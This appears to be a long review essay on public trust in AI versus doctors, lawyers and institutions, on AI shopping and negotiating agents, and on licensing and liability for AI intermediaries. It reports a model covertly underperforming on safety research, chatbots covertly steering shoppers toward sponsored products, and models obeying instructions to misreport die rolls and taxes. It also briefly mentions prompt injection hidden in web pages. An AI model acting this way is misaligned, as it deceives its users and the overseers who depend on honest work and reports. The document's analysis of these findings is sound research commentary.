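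Most people accepted AI for routine work but wanted a person to check it. When asked about translating for a patient, 52 per cent were open to AI with a final human review, 26 per cent to AI working alone, and 12 per cent wanted no AI at all. About half or more would let AI analyse and explain scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the results, but few wanted it to make diagnoses alone.

Respondents objected most to AI deciding insurance claims. About 46 per cent wanted it to have no role, and only 5 per cent would let it decide alone. Reading a scan arguably takes more skill than applying the terms of a policy, so doubts about AI's competence probably don't explain this result. People may worry that the AI will favour the insurer, which saves money when a claim is refused. A human reviewer who works for the same insurer would only partly address that worry.

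In a Pew Research Center survey, Americans were evenly divided on whether AI in medicine would make patients healthier, with 37 per cent expecting better outcomes and 36 per cent worse. But 47 per cent expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, and only 10 per cent expected it to improve. At least 11 per cent must therefore expect a worse relationship without expecting worse health. For them, the relationship has some value of its own, which fits Giddens's account of access points. These are predictions, but people's experience with doctors who use AI may differ.

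In the same survey, 60 per cent of people were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable. Two weeks later, Thompson (2026) reported in the news article *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* that most Americans are comfortable with AI weighing in on their healthcare as long as human oversight remains. Pew's question, as Yam and colleagues describe it, did not include that condition. These seemingly conflicting results are consistent if many people's discomfort is about losing human oversight.

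In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Kikuchi (2026) reports that 72 per cent of US adults consider it extremely or very important for a healthcare provider to tell them when AI is involved. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that many would then trust the provider less, which puts an honest doctor in an awkward position. The two findings are consistent, because people may want to know so that they can adjust their trust.

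Many Americans already use chatbots for health without a doctor reviewing the answers. Half of the chatbot users in Pew's survey had asked about the cause of symptoms, and 39 per cent had used a chatbot to understand lab results. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all who use chatbots for health find them helpful. Few users in the earlier PBS report trusted the accuracy of such advice, so many people evidently find it helpful without fully trusting it. For example, a patient who uses a chatbot's answer to prepare questions for her doctor loses little if the answer is wrong.

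### Trusting the chatbot more than its maker

In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, 55 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots but about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in the United States and Europe in which the public is wary of AI and trusts the executives who promote it even less.

Some of the gap the project found may come from the wording of its questions. It asked whether people trusted chatbots "to act in their best interests" and companies "to do what is right". A customer could reasonably think that a company's chatbot serves her well while the company treats its workers or competitors badly.

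Ipsos found the opposite order, with 31 per cent of people calling tech entrepreneurs trustworthy and 23 per cent saying the same of chatbots. But "tech entrepreneur" also covers people who have nothing to do with AI, and respondents may think of an admired founder more than a large corporation. Opinions also vary by country. In the United States, only 22 per cent considered tech entrepreneurs trustworthy and 38 per cent considered them untrustworthy. The surveys therefore don't establish that people everywhere trust chatbots more than their makers.

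Where people do trust a chatbot more than the company behind it, experience could explain the gap. Someone who has asked a chatbot 200 questions can base her trust on a record of useful answers, which is a form of process-based trust, but she may know the company only from a monthly bill and stories about its power. People make a similar distinction in medicine. Edelman (2025), a public relations consultancy that runs surveys on trust, reported that people's own doctors had more than twice as much influence on their opinions about public health as global health authorities did.

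The comparison with doctors also shows why the gap is risky. A patient can sensibly trust her doctor while distrusting the hospital's owners, because the doctor has duties of her own and can lose her licence if she breaks them. If the owners told her to recommend a needless operation, the doctor might refuse. A chatbot has no licence and no legal duties separate from its company's, and the company can change the chatbot's behaviour overnight. So anyone who trusts a chatbot to serve their interests must either trust the company or believe that something else, such as a regulator or fear of losing customers, will restrain it.

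### Two routes to favouring AI

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes two possible routes to welcoming AI, stewardship and substitution. On the stewardship route, people accept AI because they expect legitimate institutions to govern it well. On the substitution route, they find it attractive because they distrust the humans whose work it would do.

Suppose two patients both approve of AI in medicine. One believes the health regulator tests diagnostic software properly. The other, whose doctors have dismissed her pain for years, hopes a machine will take her symptoms seriously. The first patient's attitude resembles institution-based trust, with software in place of a stranger. The second's is closer to a shift of trust away from the profession. A scandal at the regulator would worry the first patient, while a scandal among doctors might make the second keener on AI.

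Molina and Sundar (2024) offer evidence for substitution in content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a website should remove. According to Flanders and Nungsari, their study showed that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI under some conditions. Moderation may especially favour this effect because users often suspect moderators of political bias and a machine can look neutral. People choosing a surgeon probably worry more about skill than bias.

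Ipsos has asked about bias more generally. In its 2024 survey of attitudes to AI, which the AI Index reproduces, 54 per cent of people trusted AI not to discriminate and 45 per cent trusted people not to. A year later the figure was 55 per cent for both. The set of countries changes between years, which might explain part of the rise for humans, but a gap that disappeared within a year is weak evidence that people generally prefer machines.

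Flanders and Nungsari analysed World Values Survey responses from 40,960 people in 24 national samples, most of them interviewed since 2024. About 57 per cent of those who gave a verdict on whether AI was good or bad for humanity said it was good. The best predictor of a favourable answer was the belief that science and technology make the world better, which was among the leading predictors in every sample.

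They also sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The share with a favourable view ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 per cent across these groups, so people with similar values often disagreed about AI. In some groups but not in others, supporters and critics differed in whether they believed institutions were competent and honest. Many people may therefore expect AI to do good simply because they think technology usually does, rather than because of their values or their trust in institutions.

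Flanders and Nungsari acknowledge that the survey can't identify stewardship or substitution, because its questions didn't cover whether people wanted AI to replace any particular institution. The effects of the two routes could also cancel out. Suppose half of all people would favour AI if neither route existed, but stewardship raises this to 60 per cent among people who trust institutions and substitution raises it to 60 per cent among people who don't. A researcher would find no relationship between trust in institutions and support for AI, even though both routes had increased support.

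Comparisons between countries are no more conclusive. The AI Index reports that 81 per cent of people in Singapore and 76 per cent in Indonesia trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and that Southeast Asian countries are also among the most optimistic about the technology. This fits stewardship, but generally optimistic people might answer both questions positively. The Collective Intelligence Project found that its Asian participants had relatively high trust in AI companies and lower confidence in government, which fits substitution better. Asian countries differ widely, though, and in Japan only 32 per cent of people trust the government to regulate AI.

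An experiment could separate the stewardship and substitution routes. Researchers could show some people a report of a regulator failing to test medical software, show others a report of doctors covering up their mistakes, and ask everyone how willing they are to use an AI for a diagnosis. The first report should make people less willing if stewardship matters, and the second should make them more willing if substitution matters.

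### Did trust in professions fall as AI use rose?

AI use has grown. In August 2024, 33 per cent of US adults told Pew they had used a chatbot. In Pew's June 2026 survey, about 55 per cent of respondents were users, though the question had changed and this figure is unweighted. In a nationally representative survey described in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, 57 per cent of people used generative AI for personal purposes, and 40 per cent said their use had increased over the past year.

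Stated trust in AI has not risen in step, at least in American medicine. The share of Americans who expect AI to improve patients' health has hardly changed since 2022. In Pew's earlier survey, as reported by IT-Online, 39 per cent of people were comfortable with AI in their own care and about 60 per cent were uncomfortable. In 2026, 30 per cent were comfortable and 60 per cent uncomfortable. A new "not sure" option could explain much of the difference, since about a tenth of people gave neither answer in 2026 and hardly anyone did before.

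Among American adults under 30, the share who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2026, while people over 65 grew more optimistic. Edelman's *The Trust Report 2025 in Review* (2025) found that young Americans were the most frequent users of AI, but that only four in ten of them trusted it. If using chatbots reliably moved trust from doctors to AI, the shift should be clearest among young people, but their stated views have moved in the opposite direction.

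Doctors came first in Ipsos's 2026 index of trust in professions, followed by scientists at 57 per cent and teachers at 53 per cent. In the United States, teachers, doctors, scientists and soldiers were the only professions that a majority trusted, according to Ipsos's *Professions Americans do and don’t trust* (2026). These professions have evidently kept a large lead over chatbots, but a single year's ranking doesn't show whether trust in them is falling.

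If trust in doctors has fallen, AI is only one of several possible explanations. Coleman's figures show confidence in the leaders of American medicine declining half a century before ChatGPT. Edelman's 2023 and 2024 health reports, from a time when far fewer people used chatbots, already described authority as dispersed, with friends and family more trusted than scientists and health experts to tell the truth about health. The pandemic, political division and the cost of care may all have contributed.

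People who lose trust in experts may place more trust in people they know. Edelman found that 46 per cent of Generation Z had disregarded their doctor's advice in favour of information from family and friends. *Crisis of Trust 2026* (DiResta, 2026) discusses a later Edelman survey in which people said that recent events had increased their trust in neighbours, family, friends and co-workers. These people might help someone find a good plumber, but few people have a relative who can diagnose a melanoma.

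Trust in government has explanations unrelated to chatbots. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2024 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Among people who felt they had a voice in what the government did, 69 per cent reported high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22 per cent of those who felt they had none. The Collective Intelligence Project nevertheless described high ratings for chatbots and low ratings for politicians as a possible transfer of trust, but said it was too early to tell. A transfer would require trust in politicians to have been higher before, and Gunz points out that it has been low for some time.

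Even if trust fell exactly as AI spread, researchers would need a comparison group to tell whether AI was the cause. If trust in doctors fell from 70 to 62 per cent among people who took up chatbots and from 70 to 63 per cent among people who didn't, chatbots could account for only 1 point of the 8-point fall. Even that point might have another cause, because patients who are already losing faith in their doctors have more reason to try a chatbot. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking the same people about their doctors every year and checking whether trust fell before or after each person began to use AI.

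The OECD began surveying trust in public institutions in 22 countries in 2021. Its 2025 survey kept the same core questions and added new ones about AI in the public sector. Researchers should be able to use it to track trust in courts and civil servants as governments adopt AI, but they won't learn much from it about trust in private doctors or lawyers.

### The "expertise recession" poll

In August 2026 a poll appeared to show that AI was already reducing trust in professionals. According to TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession"* (2026), 53 per cent of 15,428 respondents used AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether to agree with it. Some 46 per cent said credentials carried less weight than they once did, because AI users could now investigate claims for themselves. Use.AI, the company behind the poll, called this an "expertise recession".

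Use.AI sells a subscription that gives customers access to several AI models (Mealha, 2026, *Over 50% of workers say AI makes them look more experienced*), so it benefits if people believe that everyone now checks their doctor's advice with AI. This gives the company a reason to choose questions that will produce a headline. It doesn't make the figures false, and Use.AI's chief executive himself warned that AI had spread confidence faster than knowledge.

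The larger problem is that the poll didn't measure a change in trust but asked people to report one. TechSpot mentions no earlier poll in which credentials carried more weight. Respondents had to remember how they felt about professionals some years ago, compare that with how they felt now, and identify the cause. People do this badly, and the statement about credentials seems to have supplied the cause. Somebody who lost faith in doctors during the pandemic might agree with the statement because its first half is true of him, even though the cause it gives is not.

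Use.AI's large sample doesn't correct for bias in who took part. In a random sample of 15,428 people, chance would normally move a result by less than 1 percentage point, but that calculation doesn't account for how respondents were found or who agreed to answer. If Use.AI found its respondents in places where AI users are common, surveying a million more people from those places would give the same misleading answer. Pew's survey of 3,488 randomly selected Americans is better evidence about Americans than a much larger survey whose recruitment method is unknown.

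Checking a professional's explanation can also mean several things. It may be a sign of lower trust, which is how Perret and colleagues would count it. A patient may also look up her diagnosis because she was too nervous to take it in at the appointment, and come away trusting the dermatologist more. Patients who used to ask a sister or search the web may only have changed where they check. The poll would have been more informative if it had asked what people did when the AI and the professional disagreed.

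News coverage left out most of these uncertainties. TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* presented the respondents' own impressions as cause and effect. It also reported that 64 per cent felt more confident about challenging what professionals told them, but patients can feel able to question a doctor and still trust her, and some doctors would welcome the questions. Use.AI had already announced another trend in *How AI Is Fueling the Expert Without Expertise Economy*, based on a survey of 15,400 people. A week after announcing the "expertise recession", it published a third survey, in which most workers said that AI made them look more experienced than they were.

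## 2025 to 2026: whether AI agents can do an intermediary's work

Far fewer people let an AI agent act for them than ask a chatbot for advice, but the number is no longer negligible.

### What people hand over to agents

*As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries by the consultancy EY, found that 16 per cent had used AI that acted on their behalf in the previous six months. About 11 per cent had let AI manage their finances or do their banking, and 9 per cent had used a self-driving vehicle. These categories are broad, and even a shopping cart that refills itself counts as AI acting on someone's behalf. By contrast, the Collective Intelligence Project's survey about agents found that hardly anyone had delegated financial matters. Shops see little of this activity so far. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping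 agents to the test*, cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic.

Most of the research on what people would delegate comes from firms with a commercial interest in the subject. Hale's *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Accenture. Visa, which hopes to carry agents' payments, ran the survey reported in Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents* and published PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* (2026). Sumsub, which sells identity checks, paid for Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*.

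| Survey | Participants | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, in Chain Store Age | US consumers | 58% are comfortable with AI comparing prices, 38% with it completing a purchase and 27% with it spending without limits |
| Visa and PYMNTS Intelligence | 5,241 consumers in the US, Brazil and the UAE | About a third would let agents handle payments |
| Accenture, in Hale | Consumers | 10% trust agents to complete transactions without approval |
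| Sumsub and Blackbox | 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan | 10% are fully comfortable with agents acting independently, including on financial decisions |

Survey answers seem to depend heavily on whether the question mentions approval. More than a third of Americans are comfortable with AI completing a purchase, but six in ten would not let it spend anything without their prior approval. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, about eight in ten people preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes matters, even if asking made the agents slower. Preferences also vary by task. In EY's survey, 36 per cent would prefer AI to apply discounts automatically at a checkout, but only 21 per cent wanted an assistant that books doctor's appointments by itself.

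Blackbox asked people what they would do if an agent booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Fourteen per cent said they would stop using it, 55 per cent would keep using it but not let it handle money, and 31 per cent would carry on as before. These respondents were predicting their reaction to a hypothetical loss. The participants studied by Dietvorst and colleagues, who saw an algorithm make mistakes, were less forgiving.

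### Buying a television through an agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that an agent can use it to pay for a purchase, such as a television, without access to the user's card details.

The agent first has to find out what the shopper needs. The shopper depends on the company behind the agent to design its questions honestly, because a company that earned money from one brand could have its agent ask only about the features that brand does well. Even an honestly designed agent can ask the wrong questions. When Visa tested shopping agents, many misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not ask whether a television had to work with games.

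When the agent then searches for offers, sellers can try to deceive it by posting fake reviews or by hiding instructions to it in the text of a web page, which is called prompt injection. Shops can also block outside agents, as Amazon does according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so the man needs his agent to tell him which shops it couldn't search.

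Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes an approval step before the agent pays. The man reviews the item, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The shop depends on him here, since he could take the television and deny ordering it, and the scan leaves a record of what he authorised. The review lets him catch a wrong price, but it doesn't show him a better television that the agent passed over.

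Payment carries less risk. The card network supplies a substitute card number, so neither the shop nor the agent has the real one to misuse. If the shop sends a broken television, the buyer can return it or dispute the charge through his card company.

Card networks and shops still cover the risks they covered before, such as stolen card details and faulty goods. The new risk is that the agent chooses badly, or chooses for someone else's benefit. The main check on this is the buyer's own review, but someone who delegated the task to avoid comparing televisions may not review the choice carefully. Buyers may also review fewer purchases in future, because OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

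### Competence

Vouching for competence, as licensing boards do for doctors, is the first of the five functions that professions and their guardians came to perform for strangers. An agent can be competent by itself, but its user may have trouble telling whether it is.

Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Wahba reports that 57 per cent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. That rate would be unacceptable in a human shop assistant, but agents are improving quickly and the figure may soon be out of date.

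In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained over real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee received a budget of $100 and told Anthropic's model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated with one another without consulting the employees. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In the one market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

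Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for research purposes. In two of them, a random half of the participants had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

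People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals as equally fair. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that favourable to Opus about one time in six. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and a larger sample might have shown a clear difference. But a customer's satisfaction is evidently a poor guide to how well an agent bargained. To find that out, someone has to run the same task through several agents and publish the results, which is much easier with software than with lawyers.

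### Errors that everyone shares

Even a competent agent makes mistakes, and when millions of people use the same model, they may all get the same ones. Suppose 10,000 people have a melanoma and dermatologists miss 5 in every 100. The first doctor misses 500 cases, and if doctors err independently, a second doctor will miss only 25 of those. Now suppose everyone instead consults one AI model, which also misses 500 because it fails on an unusual type of melanoma. Another copy of the model will miss nearly all of the same 500.

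Doctors do not err independently either. They learn from the same textbooks, and a melanoma that looks harmless will fool many of them, so the real number of double misses would be well above 25. The difference between doctors and AI models is therefore one of degree. But a faulty update could quadruple a model's misses overnight for all its users, which is more damage than any medical school could do in that time. Once somebody notices the fault, a repair can also reach everyone overnight.

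Simulated markets give some evidence of shared errors. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. The best models got nearly optimal outcomes for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a business as better quality.

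Some human customers also take the first offer, but others wait. If nearly all customers used agents that took the first offer, restaurants would have more reason to spend money on quick replies than on food. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) cites research suggesting that shopping agents make similar choices and that sellers can manipulate them. Switching to another company's agent may not solve the problem. *LLM Biases* (2026) argues that some faults, such as favouring popular items, come from the transformer, the design used in nearly all language models.

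### Loyalty when someone else is paying

An agent could be excellent at finding televisions and still choose the one that earns its maker the highest commission. Professional codes forbid doctors and lawyers to put their own income first. An AI agent has no income, but the company that writes its instructions can profit from the agent's choices.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how easily a chatbot can steer shoppers. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, and randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored". Among participants who used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent picked one, about what chance would produce. The share was only slightly higher, at 27 per cent, among those who used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but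 described them neutrally. It was 61 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people.

Warnings gave little protection. In one version, participants learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on them, but 56 per cent chose a promoted book. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing in another version, the share fell to 41 per cent, but only 15 per cent of participants noticed any bias. The results did not differ significantly between five leading models from different companies.

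The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot left people worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others, and participants were about as likely to turn down a dollar to keep a promoted book as to keep another book. The books were also free, whereas in a real market, the sellers who pay most for promotion may be those with the largest profit margins, which customers pay for. If steering costs each of a million users £5, the company and its sponsors have up to £5 million to share, and each user has lost too little to bother complaining.

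Models differ in how often they recommend a sponsored product that is plainly a worse deal. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mildly instructed 23 models to favour a sponsor, then gave them a choice between two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. According to a summary by Goodie, a marketing company, 18 of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent. Developers can therefore make a model put its user's interests ahead of a sponsor's more often, but travellers have no easy way to find out whether they have done so.

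Users can defend themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and found that a short instruction from the user removed the sponsor's advantage in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful, which is when users most need protection. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think to add the instruction.

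A comparison table would not help if the bias came earlier, in the assistant's choice of questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulation to show that this is possible, though not that any company does it. Suppose the sponsored television has a superb picture but responds slowly to a game controller. If the assistant asks how much the man cares about picture quality and never mentions games, even a neutral recommender could choose the sponsored model based on his answers.

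A different conflict arises when one company's agents represent both the buyer and the seller. Lawyers generally may not act for both sides of a dispute, because any advantage they win for one client harms the other. In *Project Deal*, Claude represented every buyer and seller. Anthropic did not report that Claude favoured either side, but when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus, though the two groups of deals may have involved different goods. A company that sells a better model to one side therefore gives the other side a reason to buy it as well. The company would also see both sides' private limits, such as the most a buyer would pay.

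An agent can be disloyal even when no money is involved. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that one of the company's models did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it.

### Agents that cheat when asked

An AI agent can also be too loyal to its principal. An accountant serves her client, but the tax office depends on her to refuse to sign a false return. If agents do whatever their principals ask, third parties lose that protection.

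Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this problem. In the basic task, people rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported for themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

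- About 75 per cent were honest when they had to tell the machine which number to report for each roll.
- About 50 per cent were honest when they chose example data for the machine to learn from.
- About 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Turning a dial towards profit lets people benefit from a lie without spelling it out. The result held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, which suggests that people weren't just reading the original wording as permission to cheat. This matters for agents because people usually give them goals. A tenant who tells an agent to get the lowest possible rent hasn't told it to invent a rival offer, and may prefer not to know if it does.

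Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and AI models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and people did not ask AI models to cheat more than they asked humans. In this experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents obeyed roughly 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models obeyed about 95 per cent of those instructions in the die experiment and 60 per cent in the tax experiment.

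Warnings to the models reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting die rolls and was attached to the user's own instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well, and a company can't write a specific ban for every task its customers might think of. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the oldest responded best to the warnings, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models will refuse more often, though they may. Machines may at least leave more evidence than dishonest employees do.

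Human professionals do not always refuse either, and the human agents in these experiments were ordinary participants with no licence to lose. But a client who wants a false tax return may have to ask several accountants before one agrees, and each refusal gives him a chance to reconsider. If one popular model will prepare a false return, all of its users can get one without having to ask elsewhere.

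### Paying for mistakes and answering for them

An agent has no money of its own, so it can't perform the third function, covering a loss. The man with the television is protected if it arrives broken. If it works but is no good for games, the shop has done nothing wrong, and his card company may not refund him. He would then have to rely on the shop accepting unwanted goods.

Under Coleman's condition, whether a buyer should delegate depends heavily on whether he can return a bad purchase. Suppose a good choice by the agent is worth £60 to him in time and enjoyment. If he can return a bad one, it costs him £30 in trouble, and delegating makes sense when the agent's chance of choosing well is above 30 / 90, or 33 per cent. If he can't return it and loses £300, the chance must be above 300 / 360, or 83 per cent. An agent that succeeds 57 per cent of the time, as in Visa's test, is worth using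 only in the first case.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls on tasks that can't be undone, such as sending an email or trading shares. Sending a patient's medical records belongs in the same group. If an agent sends them to the wrong clinic, it can ask for them back, but the staff will still know what they read.

People want somebody to pay for agents' mistakes but disagree about who. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important. When Blackbox asked who should be responsible for such a mistake, 38 per cent said everyone involved should share responsibility, 28 per cent named the company that built the AI, 20 per cent the user and 14 per cent the platform where the transaction took place. It is a separate question whether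 licences, insurance or new liability rules can guarantee that someone pays.

An agent can be only partly answerable. It can keep a fuller record of what it did than any human assistant would, and it can give reasons when asked, although those reasons may not be what produced the choice, and it has no career to lose. ChatGPT Wallet's record is also mainly evidence that the user approved the purchase, so it could count against the user in a dispute.

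Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents hire other agents. A patient's agent might pass her request to a travel agent, which passes part of it to a booking agent, which picks a hotel an hour from the clinic. The patient could then miss her appointment even though every agent followed its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent in such a chain may act as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". A firm needs to answer for the whole result. Sometimes outsiders have to force a firm to accept this role. Wu and colleagues mention the case of Air Canada, which had to honour a refund that its chatbot had invented.

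### A human face

Patients judge the medical system partly by the doctor they meet, and an agent now takes the doctor's place in some of those meetings. Agents do this well in one respect, since they are patient and always available. Salvi and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search engine, but no more confident that the book suited them. They were more satisfied even with the chatbots that were steering them, so a pleasant manner in that experiment did not show that a chatbot was serving their interests.

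People still want to be able to reach a person. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 94 per cent of those who used AI daily at work wanted a human to step in when it made a mistake, and 71 per cent of Blackbox's participants thought it important to have a channel staffed only by humans. An employee who can cancel the hotel booking would meet this need, but one who can only apologise would offer little beyond human contact and might leave the customer angrier.

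### Trust or only reliance

Under stricter philosophical definitions of trust, people can rely on an AI agent but not trust it, because it has no goodwill towards them. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report that some philosophers call the idea of trust in AI mistaken and potentially dangerous.

Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is right, people may treat AI as something they can trust, and cite evidence that they do. In one study, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People also apply social rules to machines and judge them on sincerity as well as performance. Everett and colleagues treat whether people are right to think of AI this way as a separate question. They also distinguish what people say from what they do. In a study across several cultures,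 people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their minds by similar amounts after advice from either.

Feeling betrayed, rather than just disappointed, when something lets you down is a sign that you treated it as a trustee. Salvi and colleagues' experiment offers a hint of this. After it ended, they told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the same book and a dollar. The share who kept the book barely changed among people who had used the search engine. It fell by about 5 percentage points among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 3 points among those whose chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, much as the search engine did. The drops are small, and most people who had wanted their book still kept it.

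If those readers did feel betrayed, a philosopher who rejects trust in machines can still say that they had a real grievance against the people who told the chatbot to promote certain books, though not against the chatbot itself. The same chatbot would have recommended books impartially under different instructions. An agent can therefore behave loyally, but only the firm that controls its instructions can promise that it will keep doing so.

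## 2025 to 2026: licences, certificates and liability for AI intermediaries

A firm's promise that its AI agent will serve the customer is more credible if somebody can punish the firm for breaking it. Licences, insurance and audits already hold doctors and lawyers to their promises, and regulators and researchers have begun to adapt these tools to AI.

### A law firm that works through AI

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm it had allowed to provide legal services in England and Wales. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how it works. A plumber with an unpaid bill uploads the invoice, and the software checks whether he still has time to sue and whether the debtor looks solvent. It drafts a polite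 reminder for £2 or a formal letter before court action for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, it can prepare the claim and the documents for a trial.

Garfield's software needs the client's approval for every step and can't propose case law, where a language model is most likely to invent something. Named solicitors answer for everything it produces, and Garfield, like every law firm regulated by the SRA, must carry insurance to protect its clients. If bad drafting ruins the plumber's claim, he can pursue an insured firm and complain about solicitors who could lose their careers. His trust can therefore rest on the same institutions as with any other law firm.

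Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded Garfield, at first checked the documents from live claims himself and planned to move to checking a sample. Thomas (2026) reports in *Future of law* that a year later a lawyer was still checking the documents that a language model had written. Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely changed anything and that the human reviewer might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

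He could be right about accuracy. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 documents contain a mistake, and that the lawyer corrects 6 of these but spoils 2 that were fine. Her review reduces the faulty documents from 10 to 6. If better software produces 2 faulty documents, and she corrects 1 but still spoils 2, her review raises the number from 2 to 3. Neither Young's remarks nor the SRA's announcement includes an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how close Garfield is to the point where review adds more mistakes than it removes. A solicitor could still take responsibility for the documents without reading each one, much as a senior partner does for a trainee's letters.

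In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, which applies coded immigration rules to a client's circumstances and flags cases that need human judgement. Sönke Lund, who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, doubts that complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. A client usually complains that her solicitor did something careless. If the solicitor never saw her file, she may have to show that the firm designed or supervised its software carelessly, which is much harder for her to discover.

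### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further in letting software act without a professional. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules so that companies can test products. In January 2026 the state announced that a company called Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

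A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in her health. The system also checks a national prescription database, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The trial covers about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The AI may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

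Human review shrinks in three phases. A doctor licensed in Utah checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. From then on, they check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. Doctronic described a stricter first phase to Fortune (2026), in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine.

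These numbers are small for finding rare dangers. If the AI gave one patient in 1,000 a dangerous renewal, there would be a 78 per cent chance that none of the first 250 patients got one, and a 29 per cent chance that none of the first 1,250 did. After that, a 10 per cent sample would miss any given dangerous renewal nine times out of ten.

The agreement also changes what a doctor's name on a prescription means. Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, as long as the company follows the agreement. It made a similar promise to doctors who rely on the AI and only lend their names to a renewal, without direct contact with the patient. Garfield's solicitors answer to their regulator for everything the software produces, but a doctor in Utah could put her name to a bad renewal without risking her licence. Patients can still sue Doctronic,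 and the company must cover claims against the state offices involved.

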